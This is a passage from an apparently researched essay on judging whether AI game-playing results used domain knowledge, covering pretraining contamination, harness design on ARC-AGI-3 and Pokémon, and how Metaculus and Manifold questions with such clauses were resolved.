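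Researchers can't easily tell whether a model's skill is new or came from pretraining when they don't know exactly what was in the pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all their own data for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of this length but didn't increase the number they could solve when given 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond the pretraining range, did extend what they could solve.

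A second experiment is more relevant to walkthroughs. The team pretrained models on problems of all lengths in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, plus a varying number of very short problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models failed to transfer their skills to the second setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% they succeeded even on 20-step problems. The threshold may differ for large models and natural text, but a developer can't rule out that a game in the training data affected the results just by saying that it was a tiny part of that data.

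The most recent work attributes much of the disagreement to how well the base model already performs. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a mixture of problems mainly improves performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems does more to extend a model's abilities, but long training on them makes it forget easy ones, which can hide the gain. In a small image classification experiment, reinforcement learning narrowed the range of images a network could classify if it was pretrained, but not if it started with random weights. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptics on a narrower point, finding that training changed which answers models gave but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

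The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing skills and sometimes builds new ones just beyond them. Neither effect supports a claim of learning from first principles, because even the new skills are made from parts learned in pretraining. Whether reinforcement learning builds new skills matters more for a narrower clause in a forecasting question, such as one requiring that a system learn a particular game through play.

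### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to reduce this dependence on human data. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet, so a system needs another source of knowledge to surpass people. In *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a summary of a talk by Sutton, the Canadian institute Amii describes the alternative as AI that learns autonomously through its own interactions and observations.

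Sutton took a stricter position in a July 2026 speech, which 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. He said that designers should not build in what people have discovered, not even three-dimensional space or the laws of physics, which he considered details of one particular world. He argued that an agent should work these out for itself, like a baby, from actions, observations and rewards. In his proposed design, OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), the agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills for solving them. He conceded that nobody can fully build it yet.

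The comparison with a baby is weaker than it sounds, because a baby isn't a clear example of a learner that starts with no knowledge of the world. Dubey and colleagues cite research in which infants as young as two months expected objects to hold together and move as wholes, though two months of experience may account for some of that.

Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* says his new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is too complex for any simulator to capture.

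Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion by September 2026. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. One of the six new cofounders is Junhyuk Oh, the first author of the DiscoRL paper. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer of reinforcement learning "superlearners".

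If either company succeeds, it will be much easier to argue that its system did not learn the solution from human data. A resolver would still have to ask who built the system's training environments and rewards.

### Finding out what a model already knew

The simplest check is to question the model before it plays, with web access switched off. The questions should cover details that a newcomer couldn't guess, such as which item lies in a particular room. With 20 questions and four options each, a model that guesses will average 5 correct answers and get 10 or more about 1.4% of the time. People who have never seen the game should take the same quiz, in case common sense is enough to answer it.

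A high score is strong evidence that the model was trained on text about the game, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the model might produce a fact only when it is shown the right screen, or in only 2% of its answers. Even that rate could be enough to help a system that makes hundreds of attempts.

Another approach is to change the task and see whether performance drops, but the choice of change matters. Dubey's players took more than ten times as long when the team hid every visual cue, even though they could not have memorised the solution to a game built for the experiment. A model may likewise fail on a heavily disguised game only because it can no longer apply its general knowledge of keys and ladders.

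A better test would keep the familiar pictures but change the solution. In the five-square corridor, the tester could swap the key and the door. A model that had memorised "two left, four right" would fail on its first try, while one that knew only that keys open doors could still look for the key. In Montezuma's Revenge, the tester could rearrange the rooms and move the keys. If the model does much worse on the new layout, it probably relied on knowledge of the old one. To check that the new layout isn't simply harder, the tester could train an agent from random settings on both, much as Dubey's team did with their redrawn games.

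Newly made games don't need an original, provided that their solutions stay private until the test. General knowledge can still help in these games, and a close copy of an old game may have much the same solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies contamination, where test material gets into training data, as also being an obstacle to settling the dispute over new skills.

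The last check is the training cut-off, the date after which a model's training data contain nothing new. A model whose data end in March can't have read a walkthrough of a game that first appeared in June, unless information leaked early. Developers often train a model further after pretraining, so the resolver needs the cut-off for every stage of training. The resolver also needs to know whether the model could search the web while playing. DeepSeek's experience with OpenAI's answers suggests that developers may not know everything their data contain, so a release date after the cut-off is better evidence than a developer's assurance that the game was left out. This check can't rule out that a current model has read about Montezuma's Revenge, because people have been writing about the game since the 1980s.

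## Software built around a model

A pretrained model can't play a game by itself, because it only turns one block of text or images into another. A harness, the software around the model, feeds it observations, stores its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Developers can rewrite a harness in an afternoon without retraining the model, so they can easily add help for a particular game.

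### Four kinds of help

A harness can help a model perceive the screen by turning it into text. It can supply memory by sending earlier information back to the model, which keeps nothing between requests. It can offer general tools, such as a program that runs code. It can also contain task-specific routines, such as a pathfinder for one game's maps or a written strategy.

For a language model in the five-square corridor, perception would turn a picture into "square 2", and memory would record that the player has already stood on square 1. A code interpreter would let the model search through sequences of moves. A task-specific routine would instruct it to fetch the key first. Only the routine is clearly domain knowledge, though perception can include some too. A harness that labels a yellow shape "key", instead of only listing the colour of every pixel, interprets the picture and tells the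 model what matters.

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory and general tools contribute. Their harness writes every board, action and result to a log file that the model can search. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle benchmark that most of the rest of this section is about.

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
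| Log, file reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, with text search as well | 27.2% |
| Log, with Python as well | 38.3% |
| Log, with writing and editing files as well | 41.2% |

The log helped little until the model could search it with code. Neither the log nor Python contains facts about the games. The instructions contain a few general facts, such as that a rising score means a cleared level and that most games limit the number of steps. But the agent without the log received the same facts, so they can't explain the gap between 24.0% and 41.2%.

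Some routines don't need a model. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe a program they wrote that maps the states it has visited and chooses which actions to try next, without any learning. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview of ARC-AGI-3, well ahead of the language models of the time. A developer whose harness includes a routine like this should report how well the routine does alone.

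### Pokémon with more and less help

The public Pokémon runs of 2025 and 2026 mixed these kinds of help, so claims about them were hard to compare. In these role-playing games, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and wins eight badges before the final battles. In February 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Pokémon Red. The model's harness supplied screenshots, a basic memory, and commands for pressing buttons and moving around the screen.

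That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. Zhang's software read the map from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text, including which squares the player could walk on. The model could also call on copies of itself with special instructions, one for planning routes and one for caves where the player pushes boulders. The cave copy's instructions explained how boulders move.

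Gemini had got much further than Claude, but nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the model. Zhang warned against comparing them because they had different tools and information. Zhang had also adjusted the harness during Gemini's first run, after seeing where the model had trouble. A second run, with the harness left unchanged, took about half as long. Gemini therefore didn't need repairs along the way, but it still had the map and the boulder instructions.

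Later models needed less of this software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a vision-only harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the same game from screenshots. These runs are much better evidence that a model can read the screen without a text map. However, "vision-only" describes what the model sees of the game, so a vision-only harness can still store notes or include a page of strategy. Comparing step counts across harnesses is also unreliable, since crossing a room may take one command in one harness and a dozen button presses in another.

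As with Portal, the models' training data may have included walkthroughs of FireRed. This is less of a concern with OpenAI's example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cut-off.

### What ARC-AGI-3 lets a player know

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 so that walkthroughs would not help. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games and 110 private ones. Players get no explanation of the rules or the goal. On each turn, they see a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a key, click on a cell or undo a move.

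The foundation limits the games to "core knowledge", its list of priors that a player may need:

- objects persist, move and collide;
- basic geometry, such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside;
- simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing;
- some things act with intent and pursue goals.

The games can't use numbers, letters, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". That rules out a drawing of a key, which gave Dubey's players a useful hint. The designers also checked pairs of games and considered them too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test resembles Chollet's measure of priors, but it uses the lengths of real programs instead of lengths that can't be computed.

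The benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. If a good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. Later levels count for more. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level. One that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63% overall.

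### Systems prepared for the test

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes two kinds of preparation that the official leaderboard is meant to exclude. Task-specific overfitting means building a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on them. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for this kind of game in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or writing ARC-AGI-3 strategies into the harness. Even hand-picking tools for the benchmark can count.

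The official leaderboard therefore excludes the public games, and the foundation tests models that companies offer for general use. At first, the foundation planned to report official scores with no harness beyond the same short prompt for every model.

Domain knowledge is harder to check for in a model's training than in the software around it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt had not included them. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material, which a resolver who inspected only the harness would miss.

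The paper's evidence on handcrafted harnesses is mixed. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35. TR87 wasn't one of the three games, so the harness evidently helped with at least one game its builders hadn't worked on. The paper concludes that performance on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but a fairer conclusion is that this harness was general enough for some new games and not for others.

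It can also be hard to say whether a harness is specific to the test. Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica, has a main agent that delegates work to an Explorer, a Theorist, a Tester and a Solver. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, one commenter said it was extremely specific to the benchmark and had a lot of knowledge about the tasks built in. The four roles would suit almost any unfamiliar game, so they pass the replacement test, but they fail the source test if someone chose them because this benchmark rewards exploration.

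### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The semi-private games are the private set used for testing commercial models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on them with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, called the Provider Adapter.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model writes in its replies. OpenAI's models also reason privately before they reply. OpenAI found in July that the harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time from its past moves and short notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

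The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning. It also replaces old messages with a summary instead of dropping them, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

The familiar pair of scores comes from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. ARC Prize also gives the scores at equal effort:

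| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At equal effort, the adapter adds between 36 and 81 points. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the differences within the last column probably mean little. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps.

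The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to only 38.3% on the public games.

Comparing models across harnesses is the more serious problem. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The two lower scores come from the standard harness, while Astra's comes from the adapter, as a footnote discloses. Strands Agents got 99.95% from Opus 5 with its own general-purpose harness, presumably on the public games, since outsiders can't run the private ones. Astra's lead over Opus 5 in OpenAI's table may therefore come more from the harness than from the model.

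According to The Decoder, when OpenAI first published its results with the two settings, ARC Prize defended the standard harness, arguing that a uniform setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. ARC Prize now reports both conditions with labels. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to how people use models.

Later scores are at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. The table doesn't show which harness was used, and it lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the standard harness, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also came with a provider adapter. A forecasting question that asked only for "the score on the leaderboard" could therefore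 resolve on a score from a harness the question's author never considered.

### Large gains and short hints

The adapter contains no rules, maps or goals from any of the games. It lets the model keep conclusions it reached while playing, so the gain from using it isn't evidence that anyone added domain knowledge. Astra's score falls by more than a third without the adapter, so a resolver who relied on the removal test would wrongly conclude that the adapter supplied domain knowledge.

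Switching on these two settings counts only slightly as preparation for ARC-AGI-3. Two on-off settings allow four combinations, so the choice supplies at most 2 bits of information, and OpenAI had already made the same choice for its other products. Still, OpenAI switched them on after studying failures on ARC-AGI-3, and the foundation's policy treats hand-picked configurations as a form of preparation.

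A short hint can supply far more. Fox and colleagues also tested their harness on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run. Their instructions include about a dozen reminders, such as that writing "Elbereth" on the floor can keep many monsters from attacking. Someone typing eight letters at random would produce that word about once in 209 billion tries, so this reminder supplies about 38 bits. Another reminder is that going up the stairs on the first level ends the game. A model may well have read both facts on the web, in which case the reminders add little, but they are still domain knowledge.

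In ARC-AGI-3, one sentence in the prompt could explain most of a game. In g50t, for example, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use ghosts to hold switches open. GPT-5.5 averaged 56.3% on this game with PRO-LONG, and single runs produced logs of more than 320,000 lines. A developer who explained the ghosts in the prompt would save the model much of the work of figuring them out. A resolver who judged harnesses by their size or complexity would never notice, because the prompt would hardly get longer.

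### Tools the model writes for itself

ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run code. Astra made a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a route-finding program, `maze_solver.py`. It then wrote a second program that included the combat rules, a third that predicted where patrols would go, and a fourth that compared its predictions with the actual boards.

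When a model writes `maze_solver.py` itself, the file should count as learned under a clause against domain knowledge, because the only part specific to the game is the rules of tu93, which the model learned through play without being given them. The interpreter came from the harness, and the general methods, such as searching a maze for the shortest route, almost certainly came from pretraining. If a developer had written the same file beforehand, it would count as supplied domain knowledge. The model's file doesn't support a claim of learning from first principles, since the model began with a good knowledge of programming.

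An experiment by Fox and colleagues supports this view. They deleted GPT-5.5's own files after every call but left the log. The score fell only slightly, from 41.2% to 40.7%, which suggests that the model could rebuild whatever it needed from the log. Without the log, the same deletion lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9%.

How much the developers told the model to do also matters. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues instruct models to write each game as a program, test it against past observations and plan inside it. Another harness, WorldModeler, has a prompt of about 600 lines with similar instructions. In both cases, the model learned the rules using a method people had supplied. PRO-LONG has no such instruction, yet GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator for the game m0r0, used it to find routes of more than 50 moves, and scored 100%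 in all five runs. That is better evidence that the model can choose its own method, although the prompt did suggest forming testable hypotheses about the objects on the board.

All this assumes that the model starts with an empty folder. Fox and colleagues gave the model a fresh folder for every ARC-AGI-3 game, but in their NetHack test the log carried over across five attempts at the same dungeon, so by the fifth the agent could look up the layout. The agent had learned the layout from its own play, so the result is legitimate, but it isn't comparable with a first attempt.

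Tools and notes can also pass from one model to another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. GPT-5.6 had learned what was in the manuals, but Gemini received them as walkthroughs. If a question is about Gemini, its developers supplied the knowledge, and the score shouldn't count. If the question allows the two models to enter as one system, the games in which GPT-5.6 worked out the manuals are part of that system's experience and count toward any limit on attempts or training time.

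## How questions with a domain-knowledge clause were settled

A phrase such as "no game-specific knowledge" can be read in several ways, so forecasters have to predict both how well AI will perform and how the resolver will interpret the phrase.

### One forecast from three readings

Suppose a question asks whether a system without domain knowledge will average over 100,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge next year. A forecaster thinks the resolver might read the domain-knowledge clause in three ways. The numbers are invented.

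| What the clause bans | Chance of this reading | Chance of "Yes" on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instructions for playing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Those and engineered features | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Those, engineered features and reset access | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The forecaster should enter

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.58

58% is the correct forecast, but it isn't the forecaster's probability under any single reading of the clause. Anyone who sees it on the site will probably conclude that AI has a slightly better than even chance of reaching the score. The forecaster believes that AI almost certainly will, probably won't or almost certainly won't reach it, depending on what the clause means.

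If the site then announces the strictest reading, the forecast should fall from 58% to 5%, although nothing about AI has changed. A second forecaster who held the same opinions about AI but used the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would enter 32.5%. The two forecasts differ only because the forecasters expect different rulings from the administrator, though the gap looks like a disagreement about technology.

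The Brier score gives a way to measure the cost. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, so lower is better. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, a forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.244 for 0.58. If the forecaster knew the reading in advance, the expected score would be

0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.127

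So nearly half of the expected penalty comes from the wording.

### Two Montezuma questions with the same answer

A month after the Montezuma's Revenge question of January 2021, Metaculus opened a second question, *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), with the same phrase and a date 13 months later. Metaculus resolved both at 43,791 points.

| | January question | February question |
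|---|---|---|
| Date for the score | 14 January 2022 | 14 February 2023 |
| Forecasters | 42 | 35 |
| Lower quartile | 46,770 | 137,400 |
| Median | 80,950 | 1,084,000 |
| Upper quartile | 379,500 | Above 1.5 million |
| Chance of more than 1.5 million | 12.8% | 38.9% |
| Result | 43,791 | 43,791 |

The result matches the average score of Go-Explore's shrunken-screen version. The version with engineered features, which scored over 1.7 million, didn't count, which suggests that the resolver read the phrase as excluding such features. The resolver apparently accepted loading saved states. The resolver also used an average over many games, although "highest score" in the title could have meant the best single game.

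The forecast chart for the February question starts at 43,800 points, so whoever set it up had probably already taken 43,791 as the record. If so, the record under this interpretation didn't change between the question's opening and its resolution two years later.

Both results fell below the lower quartile of the forecasts. It is tempting to blame the clause, and the forecasts put a limit on how much of the blame it can take. The 2020 preprint had already reported the score with engineered features, and a record can't fall. Anyone who knew of that score and was certain that it counted should have put 100% on a result above 1.5 million. Let w be the weight that forecasters gave to this loose reading, and p the chance of passing 1.5 million on the strict one. The total chance is then

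w + (1 − w)p

This was 12.8% in January, so w was at most 12.8%. In February it was at most 38.9%. (Metaculus doesn't simply average its users' forecasts, and some of them may not have known about the preprint, so these limits are rough.)

Even if all of February's 38.9% came from the loose reading, the assumption most favourable to the ambiguity explanation, forecasters who read the phrase strictly would still have expected the record to at least triple. The midpoint of the other 61.1% of the forecast is at about the 31st percentile of the whole, which is above the lower quartile of 137,400.

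The rival explanation is that they expected progress to continue. By 2019, the shrunken-screen Go-Explore had nearly quadrupled the best average of the curiosity-driven systems before it. One more jump of that size would have led to about 169,000 points, and two to about 650,000. Neither number would have looked absurd to someone watching the game in early 2021. GowU's 196,312 points in 2026 may even be the progress they had in mind, though it came three years after the later date.

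Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between the two medians. The January forecast implied that the record would grow by a factor of 1.8 in a year, and the two forecasts together implied that it would grow by a further factor of 13 in the next 13 months. The groups were small and may have included different people. The February chart's linear scale, which runs from 43,800 to 1.5 million, may also have mattered. Its middle is 772,000, so a vague forecast would come out high. The middle of a logarithmic scale over the same range would be about 256,000.

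At least in January, the evidence that people expected progress is therefore better than the evidence that the clause confused them. The large share above 1.5 million in February could mean that a sizeable minority counted the engineered features, but it could also mean that people thought a breakthrough was likely.

### Agent57 and the 2016 survey

The phrase "no game-specific knowledge" comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three collaborators ran the survey and gave each participant a random selection of the questions. Only 19 people answered one version of the Atari question and 20 the other. Their median answers were a 10% chance of success within five years and a 50% chance within ten, or by 2026.

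The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A resolver therefore has to judge what laboratories could have done as well as what they did.

In spring 2020, DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 standard Atari games. Agent57 is a reinforcement learning system with curiosity bonuses. It learns a range of policies, from ones that mostly explore to ones that mostly collect points, and a controller learns which to use in each game.

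Grace considered the human baseline and the choice of games separately. The human testers who set the baseline had practised each game for about two hours and played for at most five minutes at a time. They could not pause, save or reload, but the survey had no rule about reset access for machines. To check whether 57 games can stand for "all Atari games", Grace went back to the paper that had proposed most of them, which had picked 50 at random from 123 eligible titles.

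Grace wrote only two sentences about the knowledge clause, saying that Agent57 probably met it and admitting to knowing little about the technical details. Grace didn't go through the agent's inputs, rewards and settings one by one. Overall, Grace judged the task more likely than not feasible, six years before the date by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance.

That verdict looks right on most readings, because curiosity bonuses and a controller that adapts during training contain no hints about any one game. The definition of "feasible" also supports it, since DeepMind would only have needed to be able to replace any game-specific part of Agent57 within a year. But that definition makes the clause harder to check, because a resolver would have to judge an agent that nobody had built.

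In the later article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander grades all 32 milestones in the survey and, unlike Grace, marks the Atari one as not yet achieved. Other people who scored the survey in 2023 also counted it as unmet.

Alexander calls the grading hard and subjective, and the table doesn't include reasons for individual verdicts. One possible reason is that the wording changed from "professional game testers" in the survey to "the best human Atari players" in the table. On Montezuma's Revenge, the human record is about 256 times the testers' average, so an agent can easily beat the testers and still be far below the record. If the change in wording decided the verdict, the disagreement is not about domain knowledge.

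The verdict hardly affects Alexander's main finding about the 2016 forecasts. By his count, experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Dating the Atari milestone to 2020 would change the count to six too early and seven too late.

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the median date for the Atari milestone was 2027, a year later than before. This may be because the experts hadn't kept track of what programs could already do, rather than because they thought Agent57 didn't qualify. The same group also gave 2027 for winning at the World Series of Poker, although Alexander's judges agreed that a program had been good enough since 2019.

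Another survey item asked when an AI could write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Language models can write this code, but their training data includes many quicksort programs. People scoring the survey disagreed about whether "given" covers training data or only what the system receives along with the task. If it covers training data, a language model could never reach the milestone, however good its code. Alexander dates the milestone to 2021, which fits the narrower reading.

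### Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours

Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives an early version of the criteria for the "weakly general AI" question. A single system must pass a Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admissions exam). It must also learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls", and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

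This clause limits what the system sees and how long it plays, but not what it knows beforehand. The 100-hour limit is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. A usual Atari training run is about nine times as long, and Go-Explore's exploration phase alone was about 56 times as long. A system that starts with random weights would have to learn very quickly to meet this limit. The clause therefore favours pretrained models, because a model already trained on text about the game needs much less play.

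A very good player who heads straight for the treasure would fail the requirement to see every room. Somebody may therefore have to tell the system to explore, and then decide whether that instruction counts as help.

The criteria demand one unified system, which can name objects on the screen as it plays or explain its answers on the SAT. Neither GPT-3, which couldn't play Atari games, nor Agent57, which couldn't talk, meets this requirement, and joining the two would produce the kind of assembly that the question expressly excludes. Some people regard the requirement as a technicality. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that uses a computer, calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, the year both systems came out.

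A trader bet 500 units of Manifold's play money on "No" in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, citing the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. The trader could win that bet even if they thought AI was already weakly general in the ordinary sense.

The forecast dates are hard to interpret for the same reason. In mid-2025, the Metaculus median was 7 February 2027. By June 2026 it had moved more than 16 months later, to 23 June 2028, even though AI had improved a great deal over that year. A listing from the second half of 2026 shows the question still open, with a median of 3 September 2027. Forecasters may have been predicting when somebody would run and publish the required tests, rather than when a system could pass them.

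In late 2025, forecasters expected AI to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes by 29 April 2026, earlier than the date forecast for the broader question. The broader question requires exploring 24 rooms, which may demand more than "learn to play", but it allows 100 hours, 200 times as long. If the two groups of forecasters had similar views, the game wasn't the main thing delaying the broader question.

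In September 2026, Joey Krug, a co-founder of the prediction market Augur, ran GPT-6 Astra on Montezuma's Revenge, and was unsure whether the run satisfied the fine print. There is plenty to be unsure about when the player is a pretrained model:

| Words in the criteria | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| "learn" | Whether a model that has read walkthroughs is learning the game or recalling it |
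| "just visual inputs" | Whether a harness may store notes or describe the screen in text |
| "standard controls" | Whether the game may stop while the model thinks, or one command may hold a button down for many frames |
| "real-time play" | Whether time spent thinking counts, and whether practice in several copies of the game adds up |

On the first point, the criteria allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data but set no similar limit for the game. The question's author had therefore thought about training data and knew how to restrict it. The limit may be missing because walkthroughs are acceptable, or because, as with other clauses written before pretrained models played games, nobody thought it was necessary. The second explanation seems more likely, but a resolver who goes by the text would have to allow the walkthroughs.

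The phrase "equivalent of" suggests counting game time, which would give a slow model unlimited time to think. Traders on Manifold have argued about the same point in the market on randomly selected games, where the AI must improve as fast as an amateur. One notes that an AI practising in many copies at once could improve quickly in real time while using far more game time than any person, and finds "Yes" implausible if game time is the measure.

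A flawless run of the game would cover only one of the four tests. The question can resolve on a direct demonstration of all four, or on a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers that it could pass them. If people disagree, the author picks two AI experts, and the three of them decide by majority vote. This procedure would settle a dispute, but it gives forecasters little help in predicting the outcome.

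### A macro for Minecraft

Markets on Minecraft speed runs have a similar problem with software around the model. Manifold's *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2027?* is one of a series with different deadlines. RSG stands for "random seed glitchless", a category in which the player gets a newly generated world and may not exploit bugs. The rules allow harnesses ("scaffolds or similar") but forbid slowing the game down or getting human help.

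One trader asked whether a scaffold could include a hard-coded macro that plays out a route through a bastion, a type of ruin where speedrunners collect gold, but nobody answered. Bastions come in a few standard layouts, and human runners memorise routes through them, so a macro would give the AI the same knowledge as code. By the source test it is domain knowledge, but this market has no clause against domain knowledge. The closest rule bans human help, which could mean only help during the run or any help at all, including a script written beforehand.

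Another trader saw a conflict with the official speed-running rules, which generally apply to the market. Under those rules, the AI could see only what a person sees and act only through a keyboard and mouse. The trader wrote that the chance could be "basically 0%" on that reading. The market stood at 10%, which would imply a 20% chance on the loose reading if traders had thought the two readings equally likely and given the AI no chance on the strict one.

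Under an August 2025 update, the AI may use mods that report the blocks and creatures in view, and a calculator that helps players find the stronghold, the structure they need to reach the final boss. Whether the macro is allowed is still undecided, and the rules leave ambiguous cases to "uninvolved persons" when the market resolves.

For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test in which Astra got further in Minecraft than any other AI system. A ten-minute run would be a very different achievement, and a library of prepared routes would make it much easier.

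### One model, two ARC questions

A training set can also be a form of preparation. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about ARC, Chollet's set of coloured-grid puzzles. It opened in July 2024. Only four people took part, and their median forecast was July 2026. The question resolved as 20 December 2024.

That day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 semi-private tasks and 400 public ones. According to Chollet's announcement, quoted in Willison (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Only the second score reaches 85%.

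Chollet also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training set. This would have been a serious difficulty under a clause against domain knowledge, because the model had practised on puzzles of the same kind and, by the source test, OpenAI had supplied task-specific data. But ARC's organisers publish those puzzles for training, and the ones in the semi-private test were new. Chollet still described the result as a "novel task adaptation ability". The title of the Metaculus question sets no condition on training or cost, so a resolver who went by the title would not have had to decide any of this.

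Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* had a cost limit of roughly $10,000. It resolved "No" for the end of 2024, less than two weeks after o3's announcement. One trader argued for "No" in a comment because o3 had passed 85% but had cost far too much. The cost limit probably decided the market, and it was easy to apply because ARC Prize had published how much computation each test used.

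The market's rules also excluded solutions that seemed "heavily overfit", judged by their results on the semi-private tasks. "Heavily" is vague, but a resolver can compare a system's published scores on the public puzzles and on puzzles it hasn't seen, without inspecting the training data.

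## How to write a clause that can be resolved

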